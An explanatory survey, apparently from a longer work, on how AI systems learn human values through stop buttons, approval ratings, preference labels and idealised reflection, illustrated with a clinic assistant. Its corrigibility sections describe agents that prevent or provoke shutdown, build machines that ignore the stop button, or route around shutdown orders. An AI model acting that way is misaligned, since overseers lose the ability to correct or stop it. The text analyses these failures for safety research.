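Deferring is worth twice as much as acting, because the nurse stops the harmful reply and lets the good one through. Other numbers would change the size of the gain, but deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

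Real nurses make mistakes. Suppose she rejects a good reply with probability *e* and approves a harmful one with the same probability. Then deferring is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

| Nurse's error rate | Value of deferring | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 |

Deferring beats acting only while *e* is below 1/3. At 1/3, a reply that the nurse rejects still has a two-thirds chance of being right, so sending it has an expected value of 10 × 2/3 − 20 × 1/3 = 0. At a higher error rate, even the replies she rejects are worth sending on average, and an assistant that cares only about the outcome would overrule her. Her verdict at 1/3 still provides about 0.05 bits of information about whether the reply is right, but that isn't enough to improve the decision.

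Deferring is therefore useful because of what the nurse knows, and it becomes less useful as she makes more errors. At an error rate of 0.5, her decisions are no better than a coin toss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

The benefit also shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it gives the reply a 0.99 chance of being right, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so deferring is better only if the nurse errs less than about 2% of the time. An assistant that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. If designers made it less confident than the evidence warrants, it would defer more often but make worse decisions. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful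 when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

A constant error rate is a simplification, since people make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyze the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*, where *s* is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) extend the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and find that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

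The game also includes no penalty for asking. If we subtract 1 unit for the nurse's time on each reply, deferring is worth 7 − 12*e*, and the highest acceptable error rate falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

A more serious assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop it. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is the old kind or the new kind. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

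| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The user makes no mistakes and the assistant shares her goals exactly, yet it serves her better by sometimes acting without waiting for her. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and get an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, though not all of it, can make the assistant defer less.

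In the clinic's version of the game, the nurse answers yes or no. The 10, the −20 and the 0.8 come from the designers or from earlier data. The error rate is part of the reading rule because it determines how the assistant interprets a rejection.

### When the machine's numbers are wrong

The assistant uses its own estimates to decide whether to defer, and those estimates may be wrong. Suppose it thinks the reply has a 0.99 chance of being right when the true chance is 0.8, and the nurse errs 10% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 8.9, so it sends the reply. In fact, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8. A programming error that turned the −20 into +20 would be worse, because even with the correct 0.8 chance, sending the reply would appear to be worth 12, and any rejection would look like a mistake.

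In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) builds several games around errors like these. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A machine tries to maximise a person's reward, which it has to infer from what the person does. In Carey's basic game, a safe action earns 1, and a risky action either earns 2 or loses 50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. The machine has the correct reward function in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a sign error makes the loss of 50 appear to be a gain of 54, and the machine doesn't allow for such errors.

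A machine with the error calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. The error coincides with the harmful case 5% of the time, which costs 2.5 on average. The person can never earn more than 2 in the remaining cases, so she loses money on average however she plays. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that it will gain by carrying on and so ignores the instruction.

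If programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can order the safe action and tell the machine to shut down if it takes the risky one anyway. She then earns 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the point where the instruction would reach it, it will take it, and the losses return.

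Carey says that a wrong prior (the machine's initial probabilities about what the person wants) causes the same trouble, and so can a machine's confusion about its own actions. Suppose the clinic's software records both telephoning a patient and sending a letter as "contact". The assistant watches the nurse telephone a hundred worried patients, predicts "contact" correctly every time, concludes that it understands her, and then sends letters instead.

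The theorem about deferring to a perfect judge still holds, but it requires the machine to have the right probabilities and the right account of what the person might value. Designers have to write both, and a stop button is most useful when they have made a mistake. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program contains large errors. The machine would also need some reason to leave the module in place. Six years later, Carey and Everitt reported in *Human Control* (2023) that nobody had yet found an algorithm that gives a system a reason to accept correction across all the plausible toy examples.

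### A switch between two utility functions

Soares and colleagues approach the stop button without assuming that the machine learns anything about human wishes from it. Their agent has two utility functions, U_N for normal work and U_S for shutting down. They want the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, but not to prevent or cause the press. Any machines the agent builds should obey the button too, and the agent should otherwise pursue U_N.

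Simply switching from one function to the other doesn't achieve this. If the agent expects 10 from normal work and 3 from shutting down, it gains 7 by keeping people away from the button. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 20, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving dangerously enough to alarm them.

Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, makes the two cases equal by adding a correction to U_S:

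correction = expected U_N if nobody presses − expected U_S if someone presses

In this example the correction is 10 − 3 = 7, so a press is worth 3 + 7 = 10, the same as no press. The agent will no longer give up any utility to change the chance of a press, and if the button is pressed, it still does whatever scores highest under U_S.

The same correction removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is designing construction machines. Making them obey the button would lower U_N from 10 to 9.9. If they ignored it, pressing the button would lead to a disaster, which U_S scores at −1,000. The correction would then rise to 1,010 and cancel the penalty exactly, so the agent compares 10 with 9.9 and builds the machines that ignore the button.

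A stranger failure is that the agent arranges for a press whenever it has bad luck. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so expected U_N given no press is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 on tails as well, so it builds the arm.

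These failures come from one technique, but Elliott Thornley has proved a broader result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines. If an agent's preferences meet six conditions, and it prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed over what it expects if the button is pressed, it will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad thinks a designer could reasonably reject this condition. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when asked.

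A designer who wants an agent to care about interference has to define interference, and "manipulation" is a value-laden word. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent penalized for manipulating its programmers may look for ways to influence them that the definition doesn't cover. Thorstad's example avoids this difficulty because the dog already understands what "drop it" means.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the switch as the most basic form of value learning from observation. The agent learns at most 1 bit of information about which of two functions applies. For the clinic, U_N would still have to specify what the ten-page list specifies, unless it pointed to the nurse in some other way.

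U_S looks much shorter, but Soares and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume, as they do, that programmers already have it. If the agent is putting up a building when someone presses the button, stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down the unfinished parts could keep some of the agent running for days. When someone presses the stop button on the clinic's assistant, it may have forty messages that it has read but not answered, including one that mentions chest pain. If U_S only rewards stopping, the assistant stops and nobody tells the nurse about that message.

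## Approval scores and preference labels

A nurse who rates each draft from 0 to 10 has 11 possible answers, so each rating provides at most log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.5, whereas a button press provides at most 1 bit. In 2014 Christiano proposed a machine that would choose its actions using only predicted ratings.

### Acting on predicted approval

An approval-directed agent takes the action that it expects its overseer would rate highest if she considered it at length. If a clinic's assistant instead had the goal of keeping patients healthy, it would send whatever reply it expected to have the best results, even if the nurse overseeing it saw no point in that reply. An approval-directed assistant that noticed a drug interaction she would never believe in would not use that knowledge. Christiano accepts that decisions can only be as good as the weaker of the two judges, agent and overseer,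 because he expects errors in the specification to do less harm than they would in a goal-directed agent. If a bored nurse quickly gives everything a 7, the clinic gets a mediocre assistant and someone will probably notice, whereas a machine that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

The agent also differs from a machine that wants someone to press its button. It asks how the nurse would rate an action, and it doesn't choose actions for their effect on her later ratings, so it has nothing to gain from cheering her up. (A wide enough search might still find actions that merely sound good to her, which is a problem for any human signal.)

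For this to work, the ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose a patient asks whether her dizziness is normal. The assistant can reassure her or ask her to telephone the clinic. It gives a 1% chance that she has a heart condition that makes reassurance dangerous, and it expects the nurse to know from the patient's record. If the nurse always gives the better action 10 and the other 0, the expected ratings are:

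Reassuring her: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

Asking her to call: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1

The assistant reassures every such patient, including the one in 100 whom the reply endangers. Christiano's own example is a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The nurse can prevent the error by rating a needless telephone call above about 9.899, since it takes only a few minutes. A 9 isn't high enough, because the call's expected rating would be 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 10 = 9.01, below the 9.9 for reassurance. On a scale of whole numbers, she would have to give both actions a 10, which hides her slight preference for one of them. Whoever chose the scale has therefore influenced the replies patients get.

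### From choices to a reward model

People struggle to give consistent scores, and one nurse's 7 may be another's 5. So companies that train chatbots usually collect preference labels instead. At the clinic, the nurse would pick the better of two draft replies to the same message.

A reward model then learns to give each draft a score, *r*, that predicts such choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

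P(she picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, she is equally likely to pick either draft. She picks A 73% of the time if it is ahead by 1 point and 95% of the time if it is ahead by 3.

Suppose the reward model initially scores her chosen draft 0.5 and the other draft 1.5. By the formula, her choice had a probability of only 27%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.3, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. If the chosen draft ends up 1 point ahead, the penalty falls to about 0.3. Training repeats this over thousands of labels. Because the same model scores every draft, each label also changes the scores of drafts that nobody has compared.

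In the last stage, the assistant writes new drafts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of draft more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant close to the model it started from. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shorter method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and directly makes the chosen drafts more likely relative to the rejected ones.

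The nurse isn't needed for the last stage, because the assistant trains against a program fitted to her past choices. The reading rule includes the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that each draft has a single score in her mind and that she chooses less consistently when two scores are close.

### How much a label conveys

Like a button press, a comparison provides at most 1 bit. If the nurse picks the draft she considers better only 75% of the time, each label provides 1 − H(0.25) bits, or about 0.19. The clinic rule with ten 8-bit weights takes 80 bits, so she would need at least 80 error-free labels to convey it, or about 424 at 75% accuracy.

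These are minimum figures. An answer provides its full share of information only if she was equally likely to choose either option in the pair, given everything the clinic had already learned. The clinic learns almost nothing new from a label on two drafts that differ only in a typing error.

Preference labels can't convey some of the 80 bits. Both drafts in a pair answer the same message, so the feature "the patient has fainted" is either true of both or false of both. Its weight adds the same amount to each total and cancels when the reward model takes the difference. The label also doesn't show whether either draft is fit to send, since the nurse may be choosing the less dangerous of two dangerous replies. The clinic could get around this by sometimes offering "send nothing" as one of the two options.

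Choosing pairs carefully can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated noisy comparisons among 100 items, each with a fixed true value, and measured how well different methods recovered those values. Their best method was a kind of tournament that favoured pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, and it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The standard method, which fits Bradley-Terry scores to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

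Their selection rule treats unpredictable outcomes as informative, which isn't always right. If the clinic already knows that the nurse considers two drafts equally good, her choice between them is as unpredictable as a coin toss and provides no information.

### Strength of preference

A label records which draft is better, but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model that people would most want.

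The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the other. Two people give identical labels because they agree about which answers are better, but they want different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Any method that uses only the labels must therefore give both people the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

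At the clinic, one version of the assistant might correct a reply that overlooks a heart attack, while another improves the wording of two harmless replies. The second version wins two of the three comparisons. In a similar example, Whitfill and Slocum value the medical correction at 100 and each of the other improvements at 0.2.

The Bradley-Terry formula measures how consistently people choose, which can be a poor guide to how much they care. A defender of comparisons might say that it does recover strength, because it turns a 95% preference into a larger difference in score than a 73% preference. But nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula gives these two improvements about the same size. Most datasets also contain only one label for each pair,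 so they don't directly show how often people would choose each answer.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. The labelers said that naming an amount made each judgement roughly 6–10% slower. Whitfill and Slocum then used the amounts instead of simple preference labels in a modified version of DPO.

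In one experiment, labelers also said which of two whole models they preferred. They could do this because the models differed on only three prompts. The method that used the amounts favoured the right model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, it was right in 92% and ordinary DPO in 33%. A tie between the models counted as a success for both methods.

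When a full chatbot was trained on the real judgements, recording the strength of each preference mostly changed which comparisons the chatbot got right. It produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% with ordinary DPO. When each case was weighted by the amount labelers would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The new method did worse on differences of style, with 55.6% against 66.7%. This is roughly what one would expect if training had put more weight on substance and less on style, although the gains are modest.

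The theorem shows that comparisons can fail for some preferences, but the 83% suggests that they often succeed anyway. Amounts of money raise a different problem. To make labelers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by how widely those amounts vary. This stops a rich labeler from outweighing a poor one, but it also gives a nurse who considers most errors serious the same influence as a colleague who considers most of them trivial, and somebody has to decide whether that is fair.

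### One label or many

Cao's model, in which values shape a judgement and the judgement shapes a signal, also gives a lower limit on error. Suppose the nurse's values could be any of *M* equally likely targets, and the machine has to pick the right one from her signal. If the signal carries at most *C* bits about the target, then:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (*C* + 1) / log₂ *M*

With 1,024 targets and a capacity of 3 bits, the chance of error is at least 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Identifying the target takes 10 bits, so at least 7 bits of uncertainty remain after a 3-bit signal. If the machine errs with probability *P*, the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 bit about whether it erred, plus 10*P* bits about which target is right if it did. So 10*P* + 1 must be at least 7, which means *P* is at least 0.6. Cao's general formula multiplies this lower bound on error by the smallest loss a wrong target can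 cause.

Some signals come close to this limit. A signal that indicates the right target 40% of the time, and a random wrong target otherwise, carries about 3 bits and leads to an error 60% of the time. A panel of eight buttons can also carry 3 bits, but it can indicate only eight of the 1,024 targets, so the machine errs more than 99% of the time.

For an ordinary preference dataset, the theorem doesn't support Cao's conclusion that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula because the machine in the theorem receives only one signal before it has to guess the target. For datasets with many labels, the paper draws a new target for each label, as though a different nurse with unrelated values had judged every draft. None of its appendices covers many labels about one fixed target.

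Labels about a fixed target accumulate information. If their errors are independent, *m* labels can carry up to *m* × *C* bits, and the lower limit on the machine's chance of error becomes 1 − (*mC* + 1) / log₂ *M*. In the example, this limit falls from 0.6 with one label to 0.3 with two and 0 with three. If the labels are noisy comparisons that provide 0.19 bits each, the machine would need at least 43 of them to reduce its chance of error to 0.1. In simulations by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, where the true values stay fixed, accuracy also increased with the number of comparisons.

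Extra labels do fail to help when the person giving them repeats the same errors. Suppose the nurse judges each pair of drafts eleven times. If she is right 75% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of her answers will be right about 97% of the time. But if she always misjudges the same quarter of the pairs because she doesn't know that two drugs interact, eleven answers are no better than one, and the clinic would do better to ask a pharmacist than to collect more labels from her. Cao's assumptions rule this case out by treating errors as independent across samples, yet it is probably the case in which the conclusion comes closest to being true.

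### Decisions before the first label

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference dataset as the product of three steps. Someone supplies a prompt, a model usually generates the candidate answers, and a person usually chooses between them. The label comes from the last step, so it can reveal a preference only about something that differs between the two answers. If the clinic's assistant mentions side effects in every draft, no label will show whether the nurse wants them there. If none of the messages mentions chest pain, the labels will contain nothing about it.

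Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, were told to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and the answers to a given prompt differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment used one model and told it to write four answers reflecting diverse values. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice. Someone whose opinions stayed the same would therefore have revealed different ones in the two studies.

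Written instructions for raters can bring the direct specification back. Suppose the clinic hires people to compare drafts and gives them a manual with a rule against preferring any draft that changes a dose. If the clinic replaces all the raters and keeps the manual, the labels about dose changes will stay much the same. By the substitution test, this content comes from whoever wrote the manual. Whitfill and Slocum take a similar view of raters in general, since they interpret the preference that training should satisfy as the developer's.

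The choice of raters matters most where the manual leaves the judgment to them. Nurses may care most about safety, patients about reassurance, and the clinic's lawyer about liability. The label for the same two drafts could therefore depend on who rates them, and the reward model would be trained to treat that label as correct.

When raters disagree, the designers also need a way to combine their labels. The usual method pools the labels and fits one set of scores. Suppose the two nurses who differ only about bluntness each label the same number of pairs, and the drafts in each pair differ only in bluntness. The strict nurse always rejects the blunt draft, and the tolerant nurse picks at random. The blunt drafts lose 75% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores them about 1.1 points lower. One nurse's absolute rule has become a small penalty, which a slightly clearer explanation could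 outweigh.

Majority voting can produce results that no set of scores can match. If one nurse ranks three drafts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, two of the three nurses prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three drafts the same score, although each nurse has a clear favourite.

### What audits find in the labels

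Researchers have begun to work backwards from labels to the preferences behind them. For each pair of answers, Movva and colleagues converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a small network to describe each difference using about four of 32 features, and used a language model to give the features names such as "uses emojis". Finally, they measured how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

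They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the results. LMArena is a website where the public compares chatbots, HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Reddit data come from users' votes.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
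| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7% |

On average, the features captured about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. This suggests much of what raters express about subjective questions is closer to a short set of weights than to an arbitrary table. It is weaker evidence of what the raters value, since a reward model may miss much of that.

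The datasets also conflict. HH-RLHF favours refusing unethical requests, whereas the strongest preference in LMArena is against refusals. Developers often mix several datasets, and a model trained on both of these would receive some contradictory feedback.

The examples behind the sustainability result suggest that the Community Alignment raters were rejecting answers that brought up sustainability when it had nothing to do with the question. A general dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their labels could still easily learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

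Designers who can see a preference in the data can overrule it. In the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues found that when one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied, people usually chose the one that complied. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest examples and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and performance on other tests didn't noticeably change. Reversing 1,000 labels takes few bits compared with a whole dataset, and on those pairs the values now come from the researchers rather than from the public.

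Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to turn labels back into a written list of rules. A language model takes each labelled pair and generates principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each one predicts the labels and keeps the best few. Another copy of the model, given only this list, tries to reproduce the original choices.

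One test used 648 pairs, each judged by four people, with the majority deciding the label and ties broken at random. A model without a list agreed with these labels about as well as a model with one, so the test couldn't show what the list added. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o without a list agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With a list derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs.

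That is a large improvement, but the one-bit rule "choose the other one" might have done better than several sentences of principles. If GPT-4o agreed 27% of the time without a list, reversing all of its choices would have given about 73% agreement.

The list also needs a capable model to apply it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when given the lists that GPT-4o had written for the reversed labels. A list of principles is therefore only part of a decision rule. The clinic's list could include both "be brief" and "explain the risks", and the model applying it has to decide which takes priority when a patient asks about a dangerous drug.

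A principle that predicts labels may not be the rater's reason for them. "Select the response that is overly lengthy" matched 57% of the LMArena labels to which it applied, though few people would say they want overly long answers. Raters may have preferred longer answers because they contained more useful detail. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists of principles may fit the same data equally well.

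*Democratic ICAI* starts from the same problem, that a label records the final choice but not the considerations behind it. In its method, simulated personas debate each comparison and offer competing explanations. This may produce a better range of hypotheses, but the label still can't show which explanation was the rater's.

As a more direct check, Movva and colleagues had a language model compare the features they had found with 5,000 of the explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices. About 60% matched at least one of the four features active in that pair of answers, against 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. So the features seem to capture some of the reasons people give, although people are not always good at explaining their own choices.

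Audits can also show where a single reward model hides disagreement. In Community Alignment, most raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Findeis and colleagues found a similar division in PRISM. For one group of participants from the same region, the recovered principles favoured concise answers, while for another they often favoured more detail. Principles from one group predicted the other group's choices poorly.

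### Whether preferences are the right thing to record

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences would be a poor stand-in for values even if raters recorded them perfectly, because people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a decision. For example, a nurse choosing between a kind draft and a clear one has to weigh kindness against clarity for a particular patient. The label records which draft the nurse chose but not the values behind the choice, so the assistant may learn the wrong lesson for a patient with different needs.

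She may also have no settled way to compare the two. Suppose she can't say whether the kind draft or the clear draft is better, and someone then corrects a small mistake in the kind draft. She prefers the corrected version to the original, but she still can't say whether it is better than the clear draft. No set of scores can represent this, because if the two original drafts had equal scores, any improvement to one would put it ahead. Forcing her to choose still produces a label, which the reward model learns as a fact about her values.

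Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also criticise the usual model of human error, of which the Bradley-Terry formula is a version. It assumes that people usually choose the better option and that their mistakes are random. But people make systematic mistakes, for instance when the wording of a choice changes their answer. A reward model that treats all mistakes as random will learn the systematic ones as preferences.

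They propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit their role, such as the standard of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. For the clinic, the aim would be replies that meet an agreed standard of care, whether or not this nurse likes them.

One reply is that somebody still has to apply the standard, since "good assistant" and "appropriate reassurance" are both value-laden phrases. The clinic would probably show a nurse two drafts and ask which one meets the standard better. Her answer would still provide at most 1 bit, and the earlier points about noise, pairs and missing preference strength would still apply.

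Changing the question could still matter. A nurse at the end of a shift may prefer the shorter draft because she has to read it, while admitting that the longer one meets the standard better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current practice confuses overall preferences like hers with judgements about a particular norm. Their criticism is therefore stronger against the questions companies ask raters than against labels themselves. The clinic could also let her answer that she can't rank the two drafts. This would raise the maximum information per answer from 1 bit to log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, and would stop the reward model from learning a ranking that doesn't exist.

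They also accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. Routine replies about tablets may be such a task, but advising people on their marriages and politics, as a general assistant does, probably isn't. If the clinic adopts a written standard, some of the value content will come from the people who negotiate it rather than from the nurse, and the clinic has to decide whether to include patients in the negotiation.

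## Pointing to what a person would decide after reflection

A label records what the nurse thought when she gave it. Suppose she approves a draft and later learns that the painkiller it recommends interacts badly with the patient's tablets. An assistant that aims at what she would say if she knew the relevant facts will stop recommending the painkiller, as long as the assistant itself knows about the interaction.

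What people want for themselves can be mistaken in the same way. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want to, and a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy. A machine that gave each of them what they want now would serve both badly.

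Designers can use idealisation to avoid this. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay by Christiano, defines the value of a possible world *w* in one line:

U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The essay then favors a second version, U′(*a*), which scores actions instead of worlds. With this version, designers don't have to decide in advance how an AI should form beliefs or compare uncertain outcomes, because the person can settle those questions while reflecting. The person also only needs to be as wise as the AI, because the AI won't choose an action for a benefit it can't anticipate, however well the person understands that benefit.

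The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky published in 2004. Under CEV, roughly, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a post on LessWrong, divides the work into steps: scientists find out how people make decisions, improve that procedure by people's own standards, and build the result into an AI. Bostrom (2014) lists CEV as a candidate for the best solution but warns that it may be very difficult to implement.

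### A simulated person with unlimited time

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, leaves most of the work of specifying values to a simulated person. He doesn't think the resulting goal solves the problem of controlling AI, but he presents it as the first precise goal he knows of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

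The construction starts with a large record of one person's inputs and outputs, such as brain scans. It defines H as the simplest model that fits the record, and T as an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. H may use T for as long as H likes, and whatever H finally decides becomes the AI's objective. Formally, the process produces a single number, which the AI tries to maximize. H can use T to simulate our world, watch what the AI does there, and set the number accordingly.

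Nobody has to run this simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post, compares the definition to "let *n* be the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". No computer could count these primes, but we know that *n* is less than half of that limit because 2 is the only even prime. Similarly, an AI might be confident, without simulating any of a thoughtful nurse's thinking, that she would never decide in favour of torturing patients.

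One critic in *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, doubts that the AI could work out even that H would oppose torture. A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the designers replace the brain scans with their hash and add an instruction to search through all possible files until one matches. If the hash is long enough to match only one file, the definition still picks out the same objective. We still know that H would oppose torture, because we know the hash came from a person, but an AI that has only the formula can't work that out. The critic suspects that raw brain scans would be nearly as useless to an AI with limited computing power.

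Christiano replies that the AI could watch people or ask them. The critic then wonders what the AI would ask, given that nobody has formally defined "torture". The objection is weaker for a system that already understands human language.

The person inside the definition might also become resentful at having to spend a lifetime in a box answering an obvious moral question, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano expects H to use T to create pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, some of them copies of H. But H would also realise that the situation is hypothetical, and Christiano admits that this discovery would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. If H were mostly selfish, the AI would serve the simulated person instead of the living one.

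With unlimited computing power, H might search every possible future for the most attractive one. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* warns that such a search would find worlds that look wonderful but conceal terrible suffering. Genuinely good worlds may be more common, since they need no machinery to hide anything, but the search would pick the most seductive world rather than a random one.

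The designers must also decide when H has to stop. If H accidentally starts an endless calculation, the process will never produce an answer. A fixed limit on each calculation, such as a million years, would prevent this, but Christiano wants H to be able to run calculations of any length.

### Finding the person in a model of the world

The 2012 construction identifies the person through the shortest program that models a record. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described how this could fail. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may be a description of the universe plus directions to where the person is.

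Rough figures make this plausible. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections, so describing each with a single bit takes 10¹⁴ bits. The observable universe contains about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Picking out one cubic metre at one second therefore takes about 268 + 58 = 326 bits. Even if the laws of physics and the starting conditions took a million bits, the description of the universe would be about 100 million times shorter than the description of the brain. (If chance events shaped the person, the program would have to list them as well, and the advantage might disappear.)

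Such a program reproduces the record, but it includes the nurse along with the clinic, the town and everything else, with no marked boundary between her and her surroundings. To find out what she would decide with an unlimited computer, the designers have to give her inputs she never received, and a program that only replays history has no obvious place to insert them.

An impostor could also match the record. Another agent with far more computing power might simulate the experiment and work out which record the machine is trying to match. It could then behave exactly like the nurse until the record ends and afterwards give whatever answers suit it. Both the nurse and the impostor fit the record, so the choice between them depends on which has the shorter description. Christiano thought changing the measure of simplicity might solve some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to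 all of them.

He was less worried about small errors in a model of a mind. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he argues that a slightly wrong simulation soon makes bad predictions, so observations of the person quickly rule it out. By then he regarded the search for the simplest model as mostly out of date. He thought the more important idea was to define people's values by what they would actually do in a favourable environment.

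### QACI

A later proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), points to a block of data instead of a brain. In the version by Leake and Persson, of the research organisation Orthogonal, someone stores the block on a computer and later stores an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the block had contained a different question.

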